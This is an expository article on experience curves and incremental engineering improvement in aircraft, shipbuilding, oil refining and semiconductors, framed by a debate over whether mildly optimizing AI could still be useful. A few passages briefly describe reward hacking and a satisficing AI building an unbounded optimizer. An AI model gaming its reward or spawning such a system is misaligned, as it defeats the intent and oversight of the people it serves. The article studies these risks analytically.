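# Experience curves and incremental improvement in semiconductors and other engineered technologies

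## Experience curves, small steps and the question about AI

An experience curve plots the cost of making one more item of a product against the number that manufacturers have already made. For aircraft, computer chips, solar panels and many other products, each doubling of that number cuts the cost by about the same percentage. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published the pattern for airplanes in 1936, and forecasters now use it widely. The usual explanation is that engineers keep finding modest improvements to the product and the factory, and these add up.

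AI safety researchers have a reason to care whether that explanation is right. If large technological gains come from long runs of ordinary engineering, an AI that does only ordinary engineering might achieve a great deal, perhaps without the dangers these researchers associate with an AI pursuing a goal as hard as it can.

### Wright's law

Unit cost is the inflation-adjusted cost of making one more item. Cumulative production, the measure of experience, is the total number of units of a product made so far. Both measures are crude. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out that no single number describes a computer, which has speed, storage and size as well as a price, and that a transistor on a modern chip is hardly the same "unit" as an early transistor that was packaged separately. They still use unit cost because it lets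 them compare products as different as beer and memory chips.

Wright's law is the claim that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. As a formula:

c = c0·x^(−w)

Here c is unit cost, x is cumulative production, c0 is the cost of the first unit, and w is a constant that differs between technologies. Doubling x multiplies unit cost by 2^(−w), whatever the value of x. Each doubling therefore reduces unit cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w), called the learning rate.

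At a learning rate of 20%, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32, one doubling of cumulative production leaves 80% of the original cost, two leave 64%, and ten leave 0.8^10, or about 11%. But ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024. A factory that has made 1,000 units needs only 1,000 more for the first doubling but 512,000 more for the tenth. So the cost of a young product can fall very quickly, while the cost of an old one with the same learning rate hardly seems to change.

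*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which the vast majority of estimated learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. After ten doublings of cumulative production, a 5% learning rate leaves 60% of the original cost, while a 40% rate leaves less than 1%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have learning rates near zero, with no significant long-run decline in cost.

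Solar panels are the favourite example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity doubled about 21 times. The article gives a learning rate of 20%, an average over several studies, but the two endpoints imply a steeper curve. A 281-fold fall over 20.9 doublings means the price was divided by 1.31 with each doubling, a learning rate of about 24%. A note to the article gets 19.3% from the same numbers because it uses 0.31 as the exponent w, when the correct exponent is 0.39. Small differences in the rate compound, so at exactly 20% per doubling, the 2019 price would have been about $1 per watt.

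Our World in Data also warns that most technologies do not follow this pattern, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. The famous curves are to some degree a selection of successful cases.

The formula does not explain why costs fall. The traditional explanation is learning by doing, or improvement through production itself, but larger plants, separate research and cheaper materials can also lower costs over the same years. Causation may also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more and so more of it is made. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) use the name "Wright's law" partly to avoid endorsing a particular mechanism.

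A smooth experience curve can combine learning within each product family with shifts to cheaper families. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected data on more than 4,400 rocket launches and found that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload. Within a single family of rockets, the rate was only about 6%. Over the last three decades, the shift of payload to cheaper rockets contributed more to the decline than learning within each family.

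### Moore's law and its generalized form

Chips gave rise to another kind of curve, with time on the horizontal axis. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) examined the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. "Moore's law" usually refers to this later version.

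*What is Moore's Law?* (Our World in Data, 2023) stresses that Moore's law is an observed trend, not a law of nature. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry expected its engineers to keep up with it.

A count of components says nothing about airplanes or solar panels. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gets around this by restating the law as a fall in the cost per transistor, since any technology has a cost that one can plot against time. The generalized Moore's law is then the claim that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, whatever the volume produced:

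c = c0·e^(−mt)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, c0 is the cost at that date and m sets how fast the cost falls. The cost falls by the same percentage every year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied this formula, with random shocks added, to 53 technologies.

Wright's law and the generalized Moore's law are very hard to tell apart on most data. If cumulative production also grows exponentially, so that x = x0·e^(gt), then solving for t and substituting the result into the formula above makes cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Lafond and colleagues credit this observation to Sahal, in 1979. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years at a learning rate of 20%, cost falls by about 10.6% every year, and a chart cannot show whether the decline is due to the passage of time or to cumulative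 production.

A government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it if production causes the decline in cost, but it may as well wait if time alone does.

### How small gains multiply

An incremental improvement is a change that a competent engineer in the field could find and that raises performance or lowers cost by a small percentage. Each improvement acts on a product that earlier ones have already improved, so the gains multiply. Three hundred improvements of 1% each give a factor of 1.01^300, or about 19.8, whereas adding the gains would give a factor of only 4. About 70 such improvements are enough for a doubling.

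The 281-fold fall in solar prices would take roughly 570 steps of 1%. That number is calculated from the total fall. Nobody has counted 570 improvements, and the real ones surely differed in size.

The calculation also depends on two conditions that engineers cannot take for granted. Each improvement must still deliver its 1% after the others are in place, and that 1% must apply to the cost of the whole machine. If all 300 improvements apply to one component that makes up half the machine's cost, the component becomes twenty times cheaper, but the other half of the cost stays the same, so the total cost falls by less than half.

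The improvements also must not cancel one another. A thinner silicon wafer saves material, but if it also breaks more often, the factory loses part of the saving through a lower yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. If half of every 1% gain is lost this way, the 300 steps give a factor of about 4.5 instead of 20.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and mild optimization

The other half of the vocabulary comes from the study of what goes wrong when people or machines optimize. A shelf bracket can serve as an example.

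A manufacturer wants a light bracket that will hold a shelf for twenty years. The engineers can't wait twenty years to compare designs, so they score each one in a computer simulation. Among brackets that can carry a set load from above, lighter ones score higher. The score is a proxy, the measured quantity that a process optimizes in place of what people want.

This proxy works well for the designs engineers ordinarily draw. They include ribs and a margin of safety out of habit, so a high-scoring design is usually a good bracket. But if a computer searches billions of shapes for the best score, it may well return one with metal only where the simulated load requires it. That bracket holds the shelf until someone bumps it from the side, because the simulation didn't include a sideways push.

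Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once something optimizes it. The popular wording, which the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, repeats, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The bracket example suggests that this is too sweeping, since the score was useful for a while. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a more gradual process, in which optimizing a metric helps to improve a system up to some point, after which further optimization is useless or harmful. Similarly, an AI that learns from a numerical reward can raise its score without achieving the intended result, which is known as reward hacking. CeSIA notes that more optimization power makes reward hacking more likely, and that in some cases a moderate increase in power increases it drastically.

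So the strength of the optimization matters. Optimization strength is how rarely an ordinary process would produce the chosen option. Picking the best of ten drawings is weak optimization, while picking a shape that human designers would find once in a billion attempts is strong. Researchers express this strength in bits, one for each halving of the set of options.

Mild optimization means choosing an option that is good enough, without searching for the best one. The bracket maker could take any design from the best tenth of the engineers' drawings and stop there. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the aim as an AI that would "not try so hard", and they find rough precedents in existing practice. Programmers stop training a model early so that it does not fit its training data too closely. Makers of chess games limit how far ahead the computer looks, because human players would otherwise always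 lose.

A general method is harder to find. Taylor and her co-authors wrote in 2016 that it was not yet clear how to measure optimization, let alone penalize too much of it. Setting a threshold does not solve the problem either. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physics allows, which satisfies the instruction. One proposed remedy is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of the options an ordinary process would produce.

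### The question about AI

Several proposals for safe AI rely on limiting optimization in some such way. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the general case for such limits. It traces the gap between what developers intend and what a model learns to estimation error and a badly specified objective, and concludes that limited optimization contains the resulting risk while unlimited optimization leads to loss of control. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposes tying the limit to the quality of the proxy, so that an AI optimizes less when its proxy for the goal is less reliable.

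Critics reply that such an AI could do nothing important. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in its essay on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and gives the extreme example of a sponge, which is very safe but no help at all. The essay counts a safe AI's work as important only if it is enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and concludes that "There are no pivotal weak uses." An AI that only made money or sped up medicine would not meet this standard.

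Chips and solar panels became hundreds of times cheaper or better, and by most accounts no one had to find a one-in-a-billion design along the way. If ordinary steps could add up to that much improvement, an AI restricted to ordinary steps might still be useful. This argument combines three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

One claim is that the historical steps were small. Moore gave this some support in 1965 when he wrote of chip yields that "Only the engineering effort is needed." Yet a smooth curve is weak evidence for small steps. With rockets, a move to a new and cheaper launcher lowers the average cost just as a better weld does. A step with a small effect may also have taken a brilliant person, or ten thousand competent ones, to find.

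Another claim is that AI can supply such steps. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, regards most AI research as "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as debugging and adjusting parameters, and considers current models good at it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He adds that AI systems have not yet produced paradigm shifts. Software is also a favourable case for AI-driven improvement because a test may take only minutes. If chips and panels improved through learning by doing, an AI engineer would need factories and production runs to learn from, and thinking quickly would not make these available any sooner.

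The remaining claim is that the accumulated result is as safe as each step. Suppose that an AI improves the bracket 300 times, each time using the same simulation to choose a modestly better design. No single choice is extreme, but the final bracket might still be as thin, and as weak from the side, as the one that the exhaustive search produced. Or it might be sound, if somebody hangs a real shelf on it every few rounds and corrects the simulation. One of an AI's modest steps can also be to build a second system that optimizes without limit. *Mild optimization*, an article on the forum LessWrong, notes that a system that accepts any adequate plan may accept this one, since it also gets the job done and may take little effort.

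## First measurements: aircraft, ships, rayon and oil refining, 1936–1965

### Wright's airplanes

Wright was working for the American aircraft maker Curtiss in 1922 when he began to study how an airplane's cost varied with the number built. He wrote in "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" (1936) that his original curve rested on only two or three points, taken from models that the factory had built in different quantities. He used the curve to estimate costs over the following years and corrected it as more production figures came in.

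In the curve Wright published, labour per airplane falls by 20% with each doubling of the number built, which engineers came to call an "80% curve". He plotted the average labour over all the airplanes built so far, while many later authors plot the labour for the latest one. The difference matters early in a production run. If the first airplane takes 100,000 hours of labour and the average follows an 80% curve, two airplanes average 80,000 hours, so the second takes only 60,000. If the 80% applies to the latest airplane instead, the second takes 80,000. Over long runs the two versions have almost the same slope.

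Wright named several causes. Workers get faster with practice, and fewer design changes interrupt them. The time spent setting up machines and fixtures is spread over more airplanes. Better tools and standard procedures let the factory hire less skilled people. Material costs also fall, though more slowly, because workers waste less and large orders earn discounts.

Only some of the decline in Wright's curve comes from learning. Spreading the setup time over more airplanes lowers the average even if nobody learns anything, and better tools require design work and investment. A single order for 1,000 airplanes can also justify tooling that a hundred separate orders for ten would not, even though cumulative production is the same. Wright was estimating costs, so he didn't need to separate these causes. Economists later made the mistake of reading the slope of his curve as a measure of learning.

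### Wartime aircraft

The Second World War supplied much better data. American factories increased production from a few thousand aircraft in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944, often building one model for years, and the government collected data on their labour hours. The wartime data also removed the worry that falling costs cause higher production and not the reverse, since the air force ordered more bombers to fight the war, not because they had become cheap.

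Labour hours fell steeply as output accumulated, and the 80% curve became a common planning rule for military aircraft. Some British engineers used the same effect to explain the gap between American and British output per worker. American plants had longer runs of the same product, while manual operations and equipment were broadly similar in both countries.

The economist Armen Alchian tested how well the rule predicted the labour needed to build wartime airframes for RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and published the results in 1963. His forecasts were wrong by about 25% on average. Errors that large are tolerable when deciding how many workers to hire, but they mean that causes other than accumulated output could also have had a large effect.

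### The Liberty ships

Liberty ships became the best-known wartime case. American yards built some 2,700 of these simple cargo ships to one standard design, welding together large sections made elsewhere in the yard. Official figures from 1945 showed labour hours per ship falling by 12 to 24% with each doubling of a yard's output. Because the design barely changed and the yards were supposedly complete when production began, economists could treat most of the improvement as learning.

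Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, checked these assumptions against wartime records in the US National Archives. He used the records to build new data on the yards' investment in physical capital and the quality of the ships, both of which earlier estimates had left out.

Leaving out capital overstates learning whenever yards add equipment as they gain experience, because a worker with a better crane produces more without having learned anything. In a hypothetical example, hours per ship fall by 20% with each doubling of output, so output per hour rises by 25%, while capital per worker rises by 40%. If each 1% of extra capital per worker adds about 0.3% to output per hour, the equipment alone raises output per hour by about 11%. That leaves only about 13% for learning and everything else, which corresponds to a fall in hours of roughly 12% rather than 20%.

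In a draft circulated in 1997 under the same title, Thompson found that gains in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards in the program, were closely associated with increases in capital per worker and with falling quality. He concluded that several assumptions central to the learning explanation were mistaken. The published article is more restrained, reporting that estimates of the learning rate are sensitive to the new capital data and that part of the measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality. Learning may well explain some of the gain, but the 12 to 24% range does not measure how much.

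Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop serious, life-threatening fractures. Welding contributed to the problem because a crack tends to stop at the next seam in a riveted hull but meets fewer barriers in a welded one. In the tankers Schenectady and Esso Manhattan, cracks ran right through the hull while the ships were in port. Haste and the square hatch corners in the Liberty design also contributed to cracking. Engineers fixed the problem with better shipyard practice, rounded corners and strips that stopped cracks from spreading.

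Hours per ship was an imperfect proxy because it counted every ship equally, whether or not its hull was likely to crack. Any shortcut that saved labour but weakened the hull therefore showed up in the productivity figures as improvement. Some loss of quality may still have been reasonable, because the Allies needed ships quickly in 1942.

### Horndal and Arrow's model

The Horndal steelworks in Sweden seemed to offer a cleaner example, because extra capital could not explain its gains. The economist Erik Lundberg reported that output per hour of work there had risen by close to 2% a year for 15 years, or about 35% in total, although the owners had made practically no new investment. Economists call this the Horndal effect.

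Wright's law does not obviously explain the productivity gain at Horndal. At a learning rate of 20%, a 35% gain in output per hour requires cumulative production to grow to about two and a half times its initial level. A works with steady output can do that in 15 years only if it has been running for about ten years at the start. An older works would need a much higher learning rate, or some reason to restart the count of cumulative production. Even without new investment, managers could have rearranged the work, and maintenance crews could have replaced worn parts with better ones. The Horndal figures show that productivity can rise in an old plant, but not that it rises without such changes.

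Kenneth Arrow cited Wright's airplane study and Horndal as motivation in "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing" (1962), the paper that brought the idea into the theory of economic growth. Economists at the time usually assumed that technology improved with the passage of time. Arrow wanted to explain the improvement from within the economy. His central assumption was that people learn only by trying to solve problems, which they meet during production, so progress is a by-product of ordinary business that nobody pays for separately.

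His measure of experience was not cumulative output. Repeating the same task soon stops teaching anything, he argued, so learning needs a supply of new problems, and new machines provide them. He therefore used cumulative investment, the total of all capital goods that the economy has ever produced. In the model, the labour needed per unit of output on a new machine is

L = b·G^(−n)

where G is cumulative investment at the time when somebody builds the machine, and b and n are constants. This is Wright's formula with investment in place of output. For airframes, Arrow took the exponent to be about one third, which means a fall in labour of about 21% per doubling. Each machine embodies what people knew when they built it, and it never improves afterwards.

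Firms therefore invest less than the benefit to society would justify, because a company that buys a machine adds to everyone's knowledge but collects only its own profit.

Taken literally, though, Arrow's model cannot produce the productivity gains at Horndal. Existing machines never improve in the model, so a works that buys no new ones always needs the same labour per unit of output. Arrow also acknowledged at the end of the paper that societies set up education and research to speed up learning, and that a fuller model would include them. His formula describes what would follow if learning were free, but neither the Horndal data nor the airplane data could show that it was.

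### Inside the rayon plants

To explain such curves, somebody had to match cost reductions to particular changes in a factory. Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, did this for rayon, a textile fibre made by dissolving cellulose and forcing the solution through fine holes. The chemical company Du Pont gave him free access to detailed cost records covering thirty years at several plants, and to much of its investment data. He could also question the people who had run the plants.

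Hollander used these records to estimate how much of the gain came from technical change and how much from economies of scale, and then to examine which kinds of technical change had cut costs. Technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the increase in productivity.

Economists usually cite the book for another result, that minor technical changes together reduced costs more than major ones did. By their account, a change was minor if people skilled in the field would have considered it fairly easy to develop before anyone had made it, however much money it saved.

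For the question about AI, this definition is more useful than one based on the size of the saving. If minor changes in Hollander's sense produced most of the gains, then competent engineers who knew the plants well could have achieved much of the progress. The same economists report his view that the supply of minor changes would eventually run out without some major change to build on. Du Pont was an unusually capable company with a large research staff, so a rayon maker with weaker engineers might not have found the same changes.

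### Oil cracking before and after the invention

While the rayon study covered one product of one company, Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, followed a whole industry through several generations of technology, so he could compare new inventions with the improvements that came after them. He studied cracking, in which refineries split the large molecules of heavy oil into smaller ones to make gasoline. The first commercially successful cracking process, named after the refinery manager William Burton, started up in 1913. It worked in batches, and operators had to shut it down every day or so for cleaning. Continuous processes followed in the early 1920s. Eugene Houdry's process, in commercial use from 1936, added a catalyst. Fluid Catalytic Cracking, which circulates the catalyst as a powder, followed in 1942.

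Enos divided the history of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from invention through laboratory and pilot work to the first commercial plant, and the beta phase covers every improvement after that. He then collected figures on how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital each process used per 100,000 ton-miles of transportation at the beginning and end of its beta phase.

The Burton process needed 56.0 man-hours of labour in 1913 and only 9.1 in 1922. The Tube and Tank process, one of the continuous processes that displaced it, started in 1922 at 12.3 man-hours, more than the Burton process then needed. Refiners had cut this to 4.4 by 1938, and Houdry's process again started slightly higher, at 4.7. Only the Fluid process started with a large saving, needing 0.8 man-hours in 1942 and 0.4 by 1955.

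Multiplying the reductions within the beta phases, and separately the changes from one process to the next, splits the total for each input:

| Input | Reduction from improving a process | Reduction from switching to a new process | Total, 1913–1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 34-fold | 4.1-fold | 140-fold |
| Fuel | 7.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 13-fold |
| Raw material | 3.8-fold | none | 3.9-fold |
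| Capital | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |

This calculation, based on Enos's figures, probably understates the role of improvement. He had no figures for the Houdry process after its first plant, so any savings engineers made on it between 1938 and 1942 are counted as savings from switching processes. Capital is measured in current dollars, and construction costs more than doubled between 1942 and 1955, which hides real savings on the Fluid process. Enos concluded that the beta phase was as economically significant as the alpha phase, and that improving a process seemed to reduce inputs more than replacing it did.

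Enos's figures measure how much progress came after the first plant, but not how many steps it took or how big the steps were. He never defined a "minor" change, and his beta phase combines larger units, advances borrowed from other industries, and greater operating skill. A much larger refinery unit may require formidable engineering, and a borrowed advance may have been a major invention in the industry it came from.

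The line between the phases also depends on judgment. Enos counted two later processes derived from Houdry's as separate innovations. They needed many inventions, though none was as great a departure as his. The alpha phase also includes much ordinary engineering. On average, about eleven years passed between an invention and the first commercial plant. Houdry made gasoline with his catalyst in 1927, and then he and his backers spent nine years getting the equipment to work at full scale.

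The figures also cannot show what would have happened without new inventions. Refiners stopped improving the Burton process when better processes displaced it, so we cannot tell whether they had run out of improvements or lost interest. A new process could also be worth adopting before it saved any labour. Tube and Tank initially used less fuel and capital than the improved Burton process, and it gave engineers a continuous operation to work on. Most of the savings in the table came from improvement, but much of that improvement was to machinery that did not exist in 1913.

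All of this work required spending of its own, whereas Arrow's model treats improvement as a by-product of production. Enos estimated that the Burton process cost about $200,000 to develop and the Fluid process at least $30 million. Most of the early inventors worked outside the major oil companies. By the 1940s research departments were producing the inventions, and so many people contributed that Enos often could not attribute an invention to one person. His sample includes only successful processes, so it omits any spending on failed ones.

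The later history of the Fluid process fits the same pattern. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, written about fifty years after the process appeared, Fluid was no more profitable in 1942 than the processes already in use, and a long series of improvements made it valuable. None matched the original idea of the fluidized catalyst, but all took "acute awareness and substantial effort."

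By 1965, economists had good evidence from two industries that changes made after an invention can be worth as much as the invention, or more. In both industries, companies paid people to improve a technology that someone else had to invent first.

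## How chips became cheaper, 1965–2005

Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, estimated that the cost of a transistor, the electrical switch used to build computer chips, had fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960. By then, a memory chip with over four million transistors sold for less than a single transistor had in 1960. The price of a packaged piece of silicon had changed fairly little, so most of the gain came from fitting more transistors onto each piece. By comparison, oil refiners cut the labour needed for cracking 140-fold in about four decades.

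### How a chip is made

A chip factory, or fab, makes many identical chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that it later cuts into dies. It builds each chip's circuit by repeating four operations. Deposition coats the wafer with a film, such as an insulator or a metal. In lithography, light shines through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating called a resist, and a developer washes part of it away. Etching removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Doping adds atoms such as boron or arsenic, which change how the silicon conducts.

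*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) describes a simple IBM process that used only four masks. The engineers grew a thin insulating oxide and fired boron ions through it into the silicon. They then deposited more silicon and etched it into strips, which became the gates that turn the transistors on and off. Next they fired arsenic ions at the whole wafer. Each gate shielded the silicon beneath it, so the arsenic formed a terminal on each side of the gate without a separate alignment. The engineers completed the circuit with another insulating layer, contact holes and metal wiring.

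All the dies on a wafer go through each operation together. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether it holds a thousand transistors or a million, so packing transistors more densely makes each one cheaper.

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Moore reasoned that adding components to a chip at first lowers the cost per component, because the components share one piece of silicon and one package. Beyond some number, so many chips contain a fault that discarding them costs more than the sharing saves. He estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip in 1965, and he expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. According to the Computer History Museum, he based his forecast that the number of components per chip would double every year on a line through five points.

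The forecast held up well for a decade. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then broke down the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959. Dies had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines and spacing had raised density about 32-fold. Together these explain a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness". For example, designers had found ways to isolate neighbouring components without wasting space and had adopted a type of transistor that packs more tightly. On a logarithmic scale, larger dies contributed about 27% of the increase, finer features 31% and cleverness 42%. The cleverness figure is a remainder, so it includes any error in the other two.

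In 1975, Moore thought cleverer design could do little more to increase the complexity of chips. The most complex chip that year was a memory made of charge-coupled devices, which sit side by side with almost no wasted area, and he thought better design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth in complexity would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

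The slowdown began immediately. Moore had expected it later because he knew that Intel, his company, had larger charge-coupled memories nearly ready for sale. Then engineers discovered that radiation from packaging materials could erase stored bits. These memories were especially vulnerable, so Intel never sold them. From 1975 to 1995, die area and line width stayed close to their earlier trends and accounted for most of the growth.

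### Why smaller transistors were also better

Finer features would have been worth much less if small transistors had been slow or had overheated. Robert Dennard's group at IBM worked out how to avoid both problems. Dennard (1981) recalls that the laboratory set up the group in 1970 to take advantage of improvements it expected in lithography.

The rule is to divide the voltage and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layer, by the same number k, and to multiply the concentration of doping atoms by k. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it does not change, and electrons move as fast as before. The heavier doping makes the electrical regions around the terminals shrink in proportion, so they don't overlap.

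The other results follow from this. The current per unit of width stays the same and the transistor is k times narrower, so the current I falls by k. Capacitance C, the amount of charge that a part must receive for each volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of its insulator. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. The time a circuit takes to switch is proportional to VC/I, where V is the voltage:

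(V/k)(C/k)/(I/k) = (1/k)·VC/I

So delay falls by k. Power is voltage times current:

(V/k)(I/k) = (1/k²)·VI

Because k² times as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses 1/k² as much power, the power per unit area stays constant.

If engineers shrink everything by only 5% (k = 1.05), about 10% more transistors fit on the chip, and each switches 5% faster. The chip can therefore perform about 16% more switching operations per second (1.05³) while giving off the same heat. Fourteen such reductions roughly halve the dimensions and give nearly eight times as many operations per second.

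To check the rule, Dennard and colleagues built two sets of transistors, one with an insulator five times thinner than the other. When they divided the large transistors' voltages and currents by five, the results matched those of the small ones, except that electrons moved about 10% less easily in the small ones. Parts of the idea had appeared earlier. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists papers on scaling from 1962 and 1972, and Moore had remarked in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster at the same power per unit area.

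Shrinking a chip sped up its transistors but not its wires. A wire shrunk by a factor of k in every dimension has k times the resistance, so signals take no less time to travel its length. Transistors also leak a little current when they are off, and the voltage needed to suppress the leak does not fall with size. This leakage ended Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) explains that, until then, Dennard scaling allowed manufacturers to keep adding transistors without overheating the chip.

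Moore called the result an exception to Murphy's law: "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." Few technologies have this advantage. Improving one property of a machine usually worsens another; a thinner silicon wafer, for example, breaks more often. For about thirty years, chip engineers could improve cost, speed and energy use together by working on one problem, making components smaller. A 16% gain in computing therefore did not require a 16% improvement in engineering, which makes chips an unusually favourable example of what small steps can achieve.

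### The arithmetic of yield

Larger dies depended on making fewer mistakes. A speck of dust that joins two wires can ruin a whole chip. If fatal defects land at random with an average density D per square centimetre, a die of area A contains AD of them on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it contains none:

Y = e^(−AD)

Y is the yield and D is the defect density. For a 1 cm² die, cutting D from 1 to 0.1 per cm² raises the yield from 37% to 90%, so each wafer gives about two and a half times as many working chips. For larger dies like Moore's, the formula means that a fab has to cut its defect density 20-fold to make a die 20 times larger at the same yield. As features shrink, particles that used to be harmless can also cause faults.

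In this formula, the defect densities of the separate steps add up, so their yields multiply (Leachman 2014, *Yield Modeling and Analysis*). If a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If each succeeds 99.99% of the time, the chance is 90%. An engineer who improves one step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the overall yield by about 0.09%, which is too little to notice, but if a thousand engineers each improve a different step by this much, the overall yield rises by a factor of about 2.5.

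Unlike the 1% improvements compounded earlier, these improvements have a limit, because yield cannot exceed 100%. Once yield reaches 90%, perfecting all 1,000 steps can increase the number of working chips by only another 11%. Higher yield alone could not have made transistors millions of times cheaper. It contributed more by making each new generation of bigger, denser chips affordable.

Real defects also tend to cluster, so several may land on one die and leave others intact. The simple formula therefore underestimates the yield of large dies. For a die with four expected defects, it predicts a yield of 1.8%, while a model by B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs, which lets defect density vary from place to place, predicts 6%. Layout also affects yield, because a particle that would join two closely spaced wires may do no harm between two distant ones (Stapper and Rosner, 1995, *Integrated circuit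 yield management and yield analysis*).

### How fabs find defects

Engineers begin by looking for patterns. They inspect wafers between steps, measure test circuits and record which dies fail at the end. They combine the results from many wafers into a map of how often the die at each position works. Low yield around the edge suggests a film of uneven thickness, while a few bad batches in a row suggest that a machine has drifted out of adjustment.

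In one of Leachman's examples, the average yield across 755 wafers was 43%, but the best position on the wafer yielded 57%. Some of that gap was luck, because he picked the best of 372 positions. After allowing for luck, he estimated that random defects alone would have left a yield of about 52%, and that problems with a recognizable pattern accounted for the rest of the loss. Such problems are usually quicker to fix, because the pattern gives engineers a clue to the cause. Reducing random defects means making the whole process and its equipment cleaner. In a survey of fabs at five companies in 2002 and 2003, Leachman and a colleague found that the two kinds of loss were about equally large.

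Defects became harder to find as chip features shrank. *VLSI Defect Detection, Classification, and Reduction from In-Process and Post-Process Sram Inspections* (1989) reports that, at dimensions of about one micrometre, inspectors were increasingly likely to miss defects, and that locating a fault in a finished chip took thousands of test patterns. Faults were easier to locate in memory chips, because a failed bit has a known position on the die.

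Once engineers suspect a cause, they have to test the remedy. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used yield data from five plants to simulate the same controlled experiments in each, and found that random variation was high in all but the best plants. For example, if yield varies between wafers by about 10 percentage points and a change improves it by one point, a conventional experiment needs roughly 1,600 wafers each with and without the change to detect the improvement reliably. A plant with noisy processes may therefore discard good ideas and adopt useless ones.

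In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) attribute the learning curve for chips to deliberate work on yields and costs, rejecting Arrow's view of learning as an automatic by-product of production. They also found that some of the knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed a process, and is lost when the company moves the process to another factory. Production still matters because it supplies the wafers for engineers to study.

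### Printing finer lines

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is roughly

k1·λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the mask and the way light falls on the mask. Typical values from the late 1970s and the mid-2000s show how much each contributed:

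| | Late 1970s | Mid-2000s | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength (λ) | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3-fold |
| Numerical aperture (NA) | 0.28 | 0.85 | 3.0-fold |
| k1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0-fold |
| Smallest feature | about 1,250 nm | about 90 nm | 14-fold |

No single factor improved more than about threefold, but together they made lines 14 times finer. Because density depends on area, nearly 190 times as many features could fit on a chip of the same size.

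Manufacturers shortened the wavelength by moving from mercury lamps to ultraviolet lasers, and much later to extreme ultraviolet light. Each new light source usually required new materials for the lens and the resist. Lens makers raised the numerical aperture with larger and more precise lenses. Both changes reduced the depth over which the image stays sharp, which is proportional to λ/NA². With the values in the table, this depth fell by a factor of about 21, and fabs had to polish wafers flat between layers to keep the whole surface in focus.

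Many improvements lowered k1. Chemists made resists with sharper edges, mask designers distorted the shapes on the mask so that the blurred image came out right, and equipment makers lit the mask at an angle. For evenly spaced lines in a single exposure, k1 cannot physically go below 0.25.

Each layer of a chip has to line up with those beneath it, and Moore stressed that alignment had to improve as fast as resolution for finer lines to bring their full benefit. He also credited an earlier change in printing with helping to make larger dies possible. Fabs had once pressed the mask directly against the wafer, which damaged both. Projecting the image through a lens instead helped reduce defect densities.

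In 1995 Moore saw no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres, though he admitted that he and others in the industry had said the same about one micrometre. Ten years later fabs were printing 0.09-micrometre features with conventional lenses.

### Learning rates in memory chips

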